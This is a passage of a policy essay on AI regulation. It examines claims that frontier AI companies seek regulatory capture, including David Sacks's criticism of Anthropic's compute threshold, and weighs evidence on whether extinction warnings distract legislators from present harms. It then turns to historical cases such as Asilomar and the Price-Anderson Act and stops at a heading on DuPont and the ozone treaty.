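Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, pointed out in 1983 that lasting regulations often have two very different kinds of supporter. Laws against selling alcohol on Sundays suited Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who had no legal competition on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers had money to offer. In the AI debate, safety researchers most resemble the Baptists and the largest companies most resemble the bootleggers, though a chief executive may be both. The bootleggers' support doesn't show that the Baptists were wrong about drink, but it is a reason to read the enforcement clauses closely, because bootleggers benefit most from a ban that isn't enforced against them.

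A company can also shape a law without paying or misleading anyone. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely in industries like AI, where technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know much less than the companies do. Legislators who realise they lack expertise turn to experts, many of whom work for the companies. *Both eyes open* (2023) adds that regulators and companies often hire from the same pool, which can lead to group-think about the risks. The legal scholar James Kwak used the term cultural capture to describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators came to share the outlook of bankers whose status they admired.

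### Sacks's charge

David Sacks has criticized Anthropic since at least May 2025, when he was the White House's adviser on AI. He said on his podcast that job losses and uncontrollable superintelligence were legitimate worries, but that Anthropic had hyped them far beyond the evidence and people should ask why. By October he was accusing the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an account sympathetic to Sacks on a partisan website.

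In August 2026 he attacked the standards body that Hassabis had proposed, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected models to wait in line for their tests while China pulled ahead. He also said the idea repackaged what Amodei had always wanted, an AI version of the agency that approves drugs.

When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September, Sacks told them to "go ahead" in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that their two companies have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down whenever they like. He argued that they don't need an antitrust exemption that would let them form a cartel, or evaluators to police competitors who are well behind. He thought that demanding their preferred rules as a condition of slowing down would look like blackmail.

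This is a good reply to the claim that a company can't slow down without a law, since Anthropic held back Mythos for four months. It is less convincing about a long slowdown. Sacks wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is for the two companies to agree not to build it. But an agreement between competitors to withhold a product could break antitrust law unless the government permitted it, and Sacks objects to giving that permission.

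David Sacks's most specific complaint, made in October, was that Anthropic's draft bill treated every model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps of training) as a frontier model. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that the leading models take about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a hundred times the draft's threshold. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually apply to most of Silicon Valley.

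A rough calculation supports him. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations costs about $14 million in computing, and a run of 10<sup>27</sup> costs about $1.4 billion. The $20 million compliance bill from the illustration would add 1.4 per cent to the cost of the larger run and more than double the cost of the smaller one. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will exceed a fixed threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

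EconoTimes also mentions his earlier argument that small, focused models put pressure on the large closed-model companies because they are cheaper and faster. If he is right, small rivals hold prices down, which is the condition for large companies to profit from a costly rule. This doesn't show that Anthropic chose the threshold in order to profit. Sacks and Amodei could both accept a higher threshold, since Amodei says he wants to cover only frontier companies.

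### Start-ups and open models

Even cheap tests can become expensive for a small company if the law requires an assessment of every version of a model. A large laboratory may sell one family of models and pay for only a few assessments, while a small firm that builds a separate version for each of its fifty clients would have to pay for fifty.

Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't see how they use it, add safeguards to their copies or take the model back. A law that required monitoring or recall would be expensive for Anthropic but impossible for an open developer to follow. If the law also made the original developer responsible for other people's modifications, large companies such as Meta might stop releasing open models, and start-ups that build on them would have to buy access from OpenAI or Anthropic instead.

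But the features that make compliance impossible also worry safety researchers. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, particularly those that people can download and customise until few guardrails remain. A model from a developer with little revenue could still help a criminal carry out a cyberattack. Exempting open or small models protects competition but may also leave out some of the models the law was written to cover.

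### Do exemptions for small companies solve the problem?

Anthropic answers the charge of regulatory capture by pointing out that the laws it has supported exempt smaller developers. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, reports Amodei's two examples, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The main burdens of both laws apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. An exemption at that level would fully spare the company in the earlier illustration, which has $50 million in revenue. Such exemptions are a strong answer to the claim that these laws will crush start-ups.

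Start-ups dispute that the exemptions free them from higher compliance costs, and Frazier advises legislators to look at what companies experience. An exempt company that buys access to a frontier model may still pay a higher price, wait longer for new versions, or have to sign a contract that passes on some of the developer's duties. One that adapts someone else's model needs to know whether the computing power used to train the original counts towards its own total, and may have to pay a lawyer to find out.

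A company that hopes to grow also has to plan for the cost of crossing the threshold. With a profit margin of 20 per cent, a developer that passes $500 million in revenue would need another $100 million in sales to pay for $20 million of compliance. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) measured a similar effect in France, where many labour regulations begin at 50 employees and an unusually large number of firms had stopped growing at 49. An AI start-up that might earn billions has much less reason to stop at $499 million, but its investors will still consider the cost. Legislators could soften the effect by phasing duties in, or by having the regulator pay for a growing company's first tests.

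### What happened to competition after the EU's data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the best-studied recent case of a technology law that may have helped large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent, largely because Google and Facebook gained share.

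These overall changes faded by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied more than four million apps in Google's store and estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones. Losing some of those apps surely did no harm to privacy, but a law that halves the number of new apps also leaves existing companies with fewer new competitors.

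Google and Facebook had lobbied against strict versions of the GDPR, so a rule can help large companies that didn't want it. Legislators therefore can't use a company's motives for requesting a rule to predict how it will affect competition. The comparison with AI law is loose, because the GDPR applies to businesses of almost every size, whereas the laws Anthropic has supported apply mainly to a handful. The GDPR findings are much more relevant to a law with a low computing threshold than to one that covers five companies.

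*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but doubts that technology companies are the main danger. It argues that they have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out in recent decades. It warns instead that lawyers, doctors, teachers and others whose income AI threatens could press the regulator to protect them from AI. An agency confined to catastrophic risk would have less power to give them that protection than one that regulated every use of AI.

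### What policy experts feared

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews about capture, held in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the interviewees then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The paper defines a policy as capture only if it both goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so successful lobbying for a good law doesn't count.

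Most of these experts feared that companies would get weak regulation, or none. Others worried about rules that would favor some goals at the expense of others. Experts in only three interviews discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and in two of those they were doubtful. One said that developers had not yet turned AI into a successful business and so had little to protect. That is no longer true, given the size of Anthropic's share sale. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is persuasive if the rules apply only above a threshold of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, but not if the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>, which a company might reach for $14 million.

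In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important way for companies to influence policy. A company that sets the agenda affects which problems officials discuss and which solutions look normal. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. One expert thought voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies have a motive to do this, because a law that copies their existing practices costs them almost nothing extra while their competitors have to catch up. The staffer also said companies like to argue about technical details, an argument officials are bound to lose.

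Wei and colleagues interviewed a small, non-random sample, and most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The interviews took place before Anthropic had supported any state transparency law, so they are better evidence of how companies exert influence than of what the companies want now.

### Counting capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) covers capture more broadly, listing 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Two researchers read each of 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms in total.

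The researchers took 25 of the 100 articles from a collection that they and their colleagues had assembled because the articles concerned capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports on AI policy, published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. (In a summary, Birhane and colleagues describe all 100 as coming from those events, but the paper describes only the Reuters reports that way.) The Reuters reports contained 170 of the 249 instances, though 11 of the reports contained none.

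The number is uncertain. Before the two readers discussed their differences, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles and had none in common in 35. The list also includes breaking copyright law and hyping a product, which may be wrong but do not necessarily change regulation. Many of the 249 instances would not count as capture under Wei and colleagues' narrower definition. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

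Their findings on the arguments that companies and officials use are more helpful here. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, and appeals to national interest, such as the fear of falling behind in a race, were also frequent. Sacks uses two of these arguments for less regulation when he warns that testing would slow American companies down and let China win. He could still be right, but by this account of capture he is repeating the industry's case, even though he says Amodei is the one serving the industry.

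### Too much law or too little

A forum post titled *reverse regulatory capture* uses that phrase for companies that accuse others of regulatory capture in order to avoid regulation. Wei and colleagues also question whether some of these accusations are sincere, citing the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and LeCun among others. Small companies lobby in their own interest too. Cédric O, a former French minister, joined the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the EU's AI Act. Sacks's career as a technology entrepreneur and investor is a reason to check his claims, just as Amodei's shares in Anthropic are a reason to check Amodei's.

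A legislator with proof of capture would therefore still not know whether to strengthen or weaken a bill. The remedy is to narrow or simplify the rule if a company has made it too strict for its rivals, and to strengthen it if the company has made it too weak. Throwing out a weak bill because it was "captured" would be the wrong response, because the company would then face no rule at all.

Anthropic's October draft may have been both too broad and too weak. Sacks objected that it covered too many companies, while critics on the other side objected that it made a dangerous model too hard to block and overrode state laws. A legislator could act on both criticisms by raising the computing threshold and giving the government more power over the few companies above it. Anthropic would then have fewer rivals paying the same costs and less protection from the regulator. If it still supported the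 bill, that would be better evidence of its motives than anything in Amodei's essays.

CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* proposed something close to this in 2023. It took the risk of extinction seriously and recommended that Congress start with it, but argued that regulation must not entrench the leading companies. Noah (2026) takes a similar position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calling Trump foolish for rejecting regulation but not wanting Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Sacks leaves less room for such a compromise, since someone who thinks the danger is slight has little reason to work on improving a safety bill. He told CBS News in September that fears of AI were "becoming a panic" and that safety was up to the developers.

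### Safeguards against capture

Independent funding has some of the best evidence behind it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

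The result supports paying AI evaluators from a levy, provided the regulator also assigns them, and counts against letting developers choose their own regulator. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments license private regulators and make AI companies buy their services, so that the state would oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. It acknowledges that overseeing the private regulators would need robust funding, and that they might help their customers cheat. Auditors in Gujarat did roughly that when they depended on the factories for work. AI evaluations are harder to check than pollution audits, though, because a second auditor can measure the same chimney, while AI evaluators still disagree about which tests matter.

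A regulator also needs its own experts. Wei and colleagues recommend funding technical expertise in government and civil society. They report that companies have helped fund technical staff in Congress, and one former staffer said such expertise sometimes makes the strictest forms of regulation less likely. The staff may be giving good advice, but a legislator could trust it more if public money funded the staff.

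In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed letting a public-interest group see all the information that the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with companies, and have the same power as the regulator to sue when a company breaks the rules. If the regulator went easy on a company, the group could act instead, so the company would gain much less by winning over the regulator. Companies might try to win over the group as well, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted groups to compete for the role.

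American electricity regulation provides partial evidence that giving consumers a representative can change regulators' decisions. Many states pay a consumer advocate to argue against utilities' requests to raise prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller (2014) found that regulators tended to make decisions more favourable to consumers where such an advocate existed. However, a decision that lowers electricity prices isn't always a better one. In AI, groups with a similar role would need security clearance or strict confidentiality duties, because test results may contain trade secrets or instructions for an attack.

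The evidence for restricting which jobs officials can take after leaving government is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners approved more applications from firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that the prospect of private work was generally associated with tougher enforcement by lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, perhaps because the lawyers wanted to show off their skill, although there were signs of leniency among those based in Washington. Approving AI models is more like examining patents than enforcing securities law, so a waiting period before joining a developer seems sensible for officials who approve models. A ban covering all technical staff could leave the agency unable to recruit.

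Financial stakes are easier to deal with, because a government can make officials sell their shares before they start work without losing any of their expertise. Birhane and colleagues found ten reported instances of people moving between government and industry, and in four of them the official still had a stake in a company while in office.

Frazier recommends sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it, and a duty to collect data on whether the law works. American states have tried sunset clauses. Colorado passed a general sunset law for its agencies in 1976, and about 35 states had one within a few years, but roughly a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs by 1990. Reviewing the agencies took a lot of legislators' time and often changed little.

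An expiry date would also give the companies another chance to weaken a law that works. A compulsory review avoids this if the law stays in force until legislators vote to change it. Computing thresholds need review more than most provisions do. Cheaper chips bring more small companies over a fixed threshold every year, while better training methods may make models below it more dangerous, so legislators would have to consider both trends before changing it.

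## Do warnings of catastrophe draw law away from harms already happening?

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about companies setting the agenda, and many critics think talk of extinction is a very effective way for them to do it. These critics believe it keeps legislators busy with a distant problem, on which the companies are the experts, while discrimination, fraud and harm to workers and consumers go unregulated.

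### Why extinction might be a convenient subject

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the economic case in Undark in 2023, responding to that year's statement on extinction. He thought most of the signatories were sincere, but argued that warning about a hypothetical threat costs a company far less than fixing the bias, errors and surveillance in products it already sells. Those repairs require staff, and investors had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off many of the people who worked on privacy and ethics. He expected action against extinction to amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. As for why governments couldn't deal with both, he wrote that "money and attention are finite".

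OpenAI's May 2023 proposals, which exempted its existing products, fit his account. His forecast about remedies has been less accurate, since legislators have passed binding laws on frontier models and Amodei has asked for stricter ones.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decision-making, published a more recent version of this argument. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI executives with the cigarette executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer damaging evidence by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives talk up future dangers instead. He points out that none of the executives who called for a moratorium on new models in March 2023 observed one. The European Commission's 2021 list of AI risks did not include the collapse of society, but by September 2023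 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the language of the extinction statement. In the same speech she praised the voluntary rules of American companies, and he says that within months she was pushing to weaken the AI Act.

Kayser-Bril describes a sequence of events but cites nothing to show that fear of extinction changed von der Leyen's mind about the Act. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say that Kayser-Bril's organisation, AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously as well as current ones.

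El Louadi makes a scholarly version of the argument and names three consequences. He says money and attention go to rules for a technology that does not exist, dominant companies escape antitrust and privacy law by posing as the only credible guardians of safety, and the public accepts present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. He calls these consequences observable but measures none of them. He also doesn't clearly separate observed risks from speculative ones. He lists more than 300 million jobs "at risk" as a current impact, although those jobs have not yet been lost.

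Part of the argument holds even if the warnings are true. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* points out that AI can do terrible harm while obeying its owners. Its example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham. A rule against losing control of AI would not cover such a system. It also would not cover a program that rejects older job applicants, which may need a tiny fraction of the computing power that makes a model "frontier" in law. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reports that the number of recorded incidents has surged as more people use AI, and suggests that current prevention efforts may be falling short.

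Legislators need laws on present harms whatever they decide about catastrophe. It is much harder to show that warnings of catastrophe are the reason such laws are missing.

### What 10,800 people thought after reading the headlines

The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

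Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across topics.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential threats changed the ratings. The adjusted P value is the probability of getting a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

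| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
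| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

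One result does point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop. A rough calculation from its published figures puts the true effect there between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.15. Extinction headlines probably distract individual readers only slightly, if at all.

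The participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, so we can't infer the effects of years of such coverage from their responses. They could also rate both extinction and job discrimination nine out of ten, whereas a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. Hoes put the finding more cautiously than the article's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

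Public concern is also a poor guide to what governments do. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post that cites the poll, notes that the federal government was removing barriers for the industry at the time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, accepts that the experiments count against the simple theory that warnings of catastrophe distract individuals. The effect on institutions matters more to a legislator, and the survey says the experiments leave open whether institutions shift their agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

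### What legislators have been discussing

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction argument into testable claims. For each effect that critics describe, such as politicians concentrating on future AI, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it takes anything away from efforts to address present harms. They find little support for any of these claims. Their best example is from September 2024, when California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophic risk.

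Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, but anyone can look up the bills. A more serious problem is that Swoboda and colleagues infer too much from the growing attention to both kinds of harm. Present harms might have received even more attention without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues do concede there may be some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

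Company leaders' warnings of extinction do not seem to have drawn American state committees away from present harms. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reviews the reports of 18 state committees set up to study AI. All but one date from 2023 or later, when company leaders were already giving these warnings. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 61 per cent of the reports and misinformation in 44 per cent. Only 13 per cent mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none discussed AI pursuing goals of its own.

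The committees did neglect present harms in another way, by focusing on AI's benefits. They discussed benefits in more depth than risks across the sectors studied, and for agriculture they mentioned no risks. Eleven of the 18 wanted AI to help their state's economy. Hope of economic growth is therefore more likely than fear of extinction to have distracted them from present harms. That hope was also one reason the Trump administration proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have removed protections against those harms. Congress rejected the proposal.

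Evidence from Washington is more favourable to the critics. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and she argues that their stories about AI made some kinds of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American. But one of the six hearings was about journalism and another was about election deepfakes, so industry witnesses can dominate discussions of present harms too.

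Members of Congress can also raise present harms and catastrophe in the same meeting. At a House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026, one member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots and another about deepfake pornography before the discussion turned to destruction, according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Nobody knows what else they would have discussed if they had not spent time on destruction.

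News coverage influences what legislators hear about. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a language model to label the risks in a large collection of news reports, and existential risk made up only about 3.5 per cent of the labels. The share was probably higher in the autumn of 2026, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essays. *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026) attributes the complaint in its title to Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school.

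Opponents of a law on catastrophic risk can use present harms as a distraction too. Before the governor vetoed SB 1047, several members of Congress urged him to reject it, partly because it neglected problems such as workers losing their jobs. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called this argument "bad-faith whataboutism", according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. The members may have been sincere, but the veto did not protect any workers. A legislator who hears either version of the argument should ask whether the speaker supports a bill on the harm they call more urgent.

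### Europe's dates and California's

The EU's timetable for its AI Act might suggest that warnings of catastrophe have drawn law away from existing harms. The Act has one set of duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and another for people who make or use AI for high-risk purposes such as hiring, lending and education. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as planned. Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin the same day, but the EU postponed them by 16 months, to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028.

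A person who loses a job offer to a biased program must therefore wait longer for the Act's protection, while the rules that address large-scale danger are already enforceable. But the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, months before Amodei and others began asking for binding rules in 2026, so their requests can't have caused it. Earlier warnings could have, but there are simpler explanations. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. The high-risk rules also apply to very many ordinary businesses, many of which can lobby their own governments, whereas only a small group of developers make the largest models. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, cited complexity and competitiveness when they asked for a two-year pause on both sets of duties.

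The two sets of rules don't divide neatly into future and present harms either. Developers of general-purpose models must also have a policy on copyright, which is a present dispute. The Act's bans on social scoring and on most emotion recognition at work have applied since February 2025. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. People who fear extinction also complain that the Act does not directly confront that risk (*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

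California's decisions support different answers depending on the year. In 2024 the governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, on frontier models. In the autumn of 2025 he signed SB 53, also on frontier models, and two weeks later vetoed a bill to limit employers' use of AI to discipline and dismiss workers. In September 2026 the state passed both frontier-AI and worker-protection laws, so one state can evidently do both in a month. In each year, unions, employers, elections and the wording of the bills also affected the outcome.

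Counting bills across many states would be better than choosing one state, but a raw count would not be enough. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026) reports that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects from deepfakes and biased decisions to rogue AI. A researcher would have to sort the bills by subject and judge their strength, because a ban enforced with inspections and fines does more than a study committee.

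### How to find out

Nobody has measured how much legislators would have done about present harms without the warnings. An experiment could estimate part of this. Researchers could recruit from the more than 7,000 American state legislators, offer a random half of those who agree to take part a briefing on catastrophic AI risk, and offer the rest a briefing on an unrelated subject. Over the next session, they would count the bills each group sponsors on discrimination, fraud and labour harms, the hours their staff spend on them, and their votes on enforcement funding.

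Suppose, with invented numbers, that each office in both groups spent 20 hours on present harms in the year before the briefing. In the year after, the offices briefed on catastrophe each spent 30 hours and the others each spent 35. Comparing the groups would show that the briefing reduced the time each briefed office spent on present harms by five hours. Anyone who looked only at the briefed offices would see their hours rise by half and wrongly conclude that there was no distraction. If the briefed offices had each spent 40 hours instead, the briefing would have increased attention to present harms, as Swoboda and colleagues think warnings sometimes do.

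One briefing is much weaker than three years of speeches by famous executives, so a small effect in the experiment would not rule out a large effect outside it. To check for one, researchers could ask the European Commission for its staffing plans since 2023 and its papers on the postponement. If the Commission moved staff from work on the late high-risk standards to general-purpose models because of warnings about extinction, that would be direct evidence of distraction. If the papers discuss only missing standards and costs to business, Kayser-Bril's explanation would be much weaker.

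## What happened when other industries warned of their own risks or asked for regulation?

Most industries play down their dangers. Kayser-Bril, who contrasts AI executives with cigarette makers, says even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents. But molecular biologists publicly warned about their own experiments in 1974, and several industries have asked Congress to regulate them. These cases show what insiders said, what they stood to gain, what outsiders knew about the danger, and what the law then achieved.

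### Gene-splicing, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. In April 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, agreed to ask researchers everywhere to suspend the experiments it thought most dangerous. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments that used animal tumour viruses or might make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

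The following February, scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with some lawyers and reporters present. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines that required stricter containment for riskier experiments and prohibited a few.

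The biologists who signed the appeal were halting some of their own work. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports that Berg was later reluctant to say whether he regretted speaking out, given the public outcry and threats of regulation that followed. But biologists also had a reason to write rules before politicians did. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban that would have applied to Harvard and MIT (Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015)). Congress considered several bills over the next two years and passed none. Some biologists soon had money at stake as well. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the appeal, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

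When Berg's committee made its appeal, nobody had seen a recombinant organism hurt anyone, so its warning was based on reasoning about what might happen. In the late 1970s Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at the NIH tested some of that reasoning by giving mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. They found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules over the following years, as laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers did not appear.

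*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) takes this history as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. But the NIH could also withhold grants from institutions whose researchers broke the rules. It had no such power over private companies, and no agency has it over AI companies, which pay for their own research. An essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society criticises using Asilomar as a model for other technologies. The organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, so the experts who assessed the dangers had also chosen which ones to discuss.

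The biologists seem to have been sincere and to have overestimated the danger. Their mistake did little lasting harm because the NIH kept revising the rules as evidence came in.

### Nuclear power and limited liability, 1957

In 1954 Congress ended the government's monopoly on nuclear power, hoping that private companies would build reactors, but the companies held back. A Westinghouse vice president testified that his company would not build even a test reactor unless Congress protected it from liability to the public, according to Multinational Monitor (1986). The industry said that a major accident was very unlikely but could lead to claims exceeding all the insurance it could buy.

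The companies had an interest in making someone else pay for accidents, so their refusal may have been partly a bargaining tactic. But insurers would have earned premiums by covering reactors, and they were also unwilling to take on the risk, according to the encyclopedia entry *Price-Anderson Act (1957)*. In March 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the Atomic Energy Commission that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage to property. The commission promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it, so it had little reason to exaggerate the danger.

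Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that summer with little controversy or discussion, according to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*. US Congress' *Public Law 85-256* (1957) gives its purposes as "to protect the public and to encourage the development of the atomic energy industry". Reactor owners had to buy $60 million of private insurance, which was all that insurers would sell, and the government would pay up to $500 million more. Victims could claim no more than that $560 million in total, which was 8 per cent of the damage in Brookhaven's worst case.

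The companies then built reactors. A memorandum to President Ford in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 15323* (1974) still called liability without the Act "a major, if not fatal, obstacle" to the industry's growth. In 1975 Congress began to move the cost of accidents from taxpayers to reactor owners. EBSCO reports that each plant now carries $500 million of insurance and that, if an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and contributions could cover about $15.5 billion.

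It is hard to say whether this has been a good law, because the United States has not had an accident large enough to test the limit. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs. But after the Fukushima accident, the Japanese government estimated in 2016 that compensation and clean-up outside the plant would cost 13.5 trillion yen, then about $115 billion, more than seven times the American limit.

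Economists also disagree about how much the limit is worth to a reactor's owner. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated about $22 million a year per reactor in 1990, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. Any estimate depends heavily on the chance of a very large accident, which nobody can observe.

Westinghouse's refusal to build reactors without liability protection was better evidence of danger than a speech would have been, because the company was turning down business. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which reduced what an accident could cost the company. This made reactors more attractive to build but did not make them safer. The Act also covered suppliers, partly to protect small firms with few assets, but critics such as Ralph Nader complained that it shielded large companies like Westinghouse and General Electric as well.

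### DuPont and the ozone treaty, 1986 to 1988

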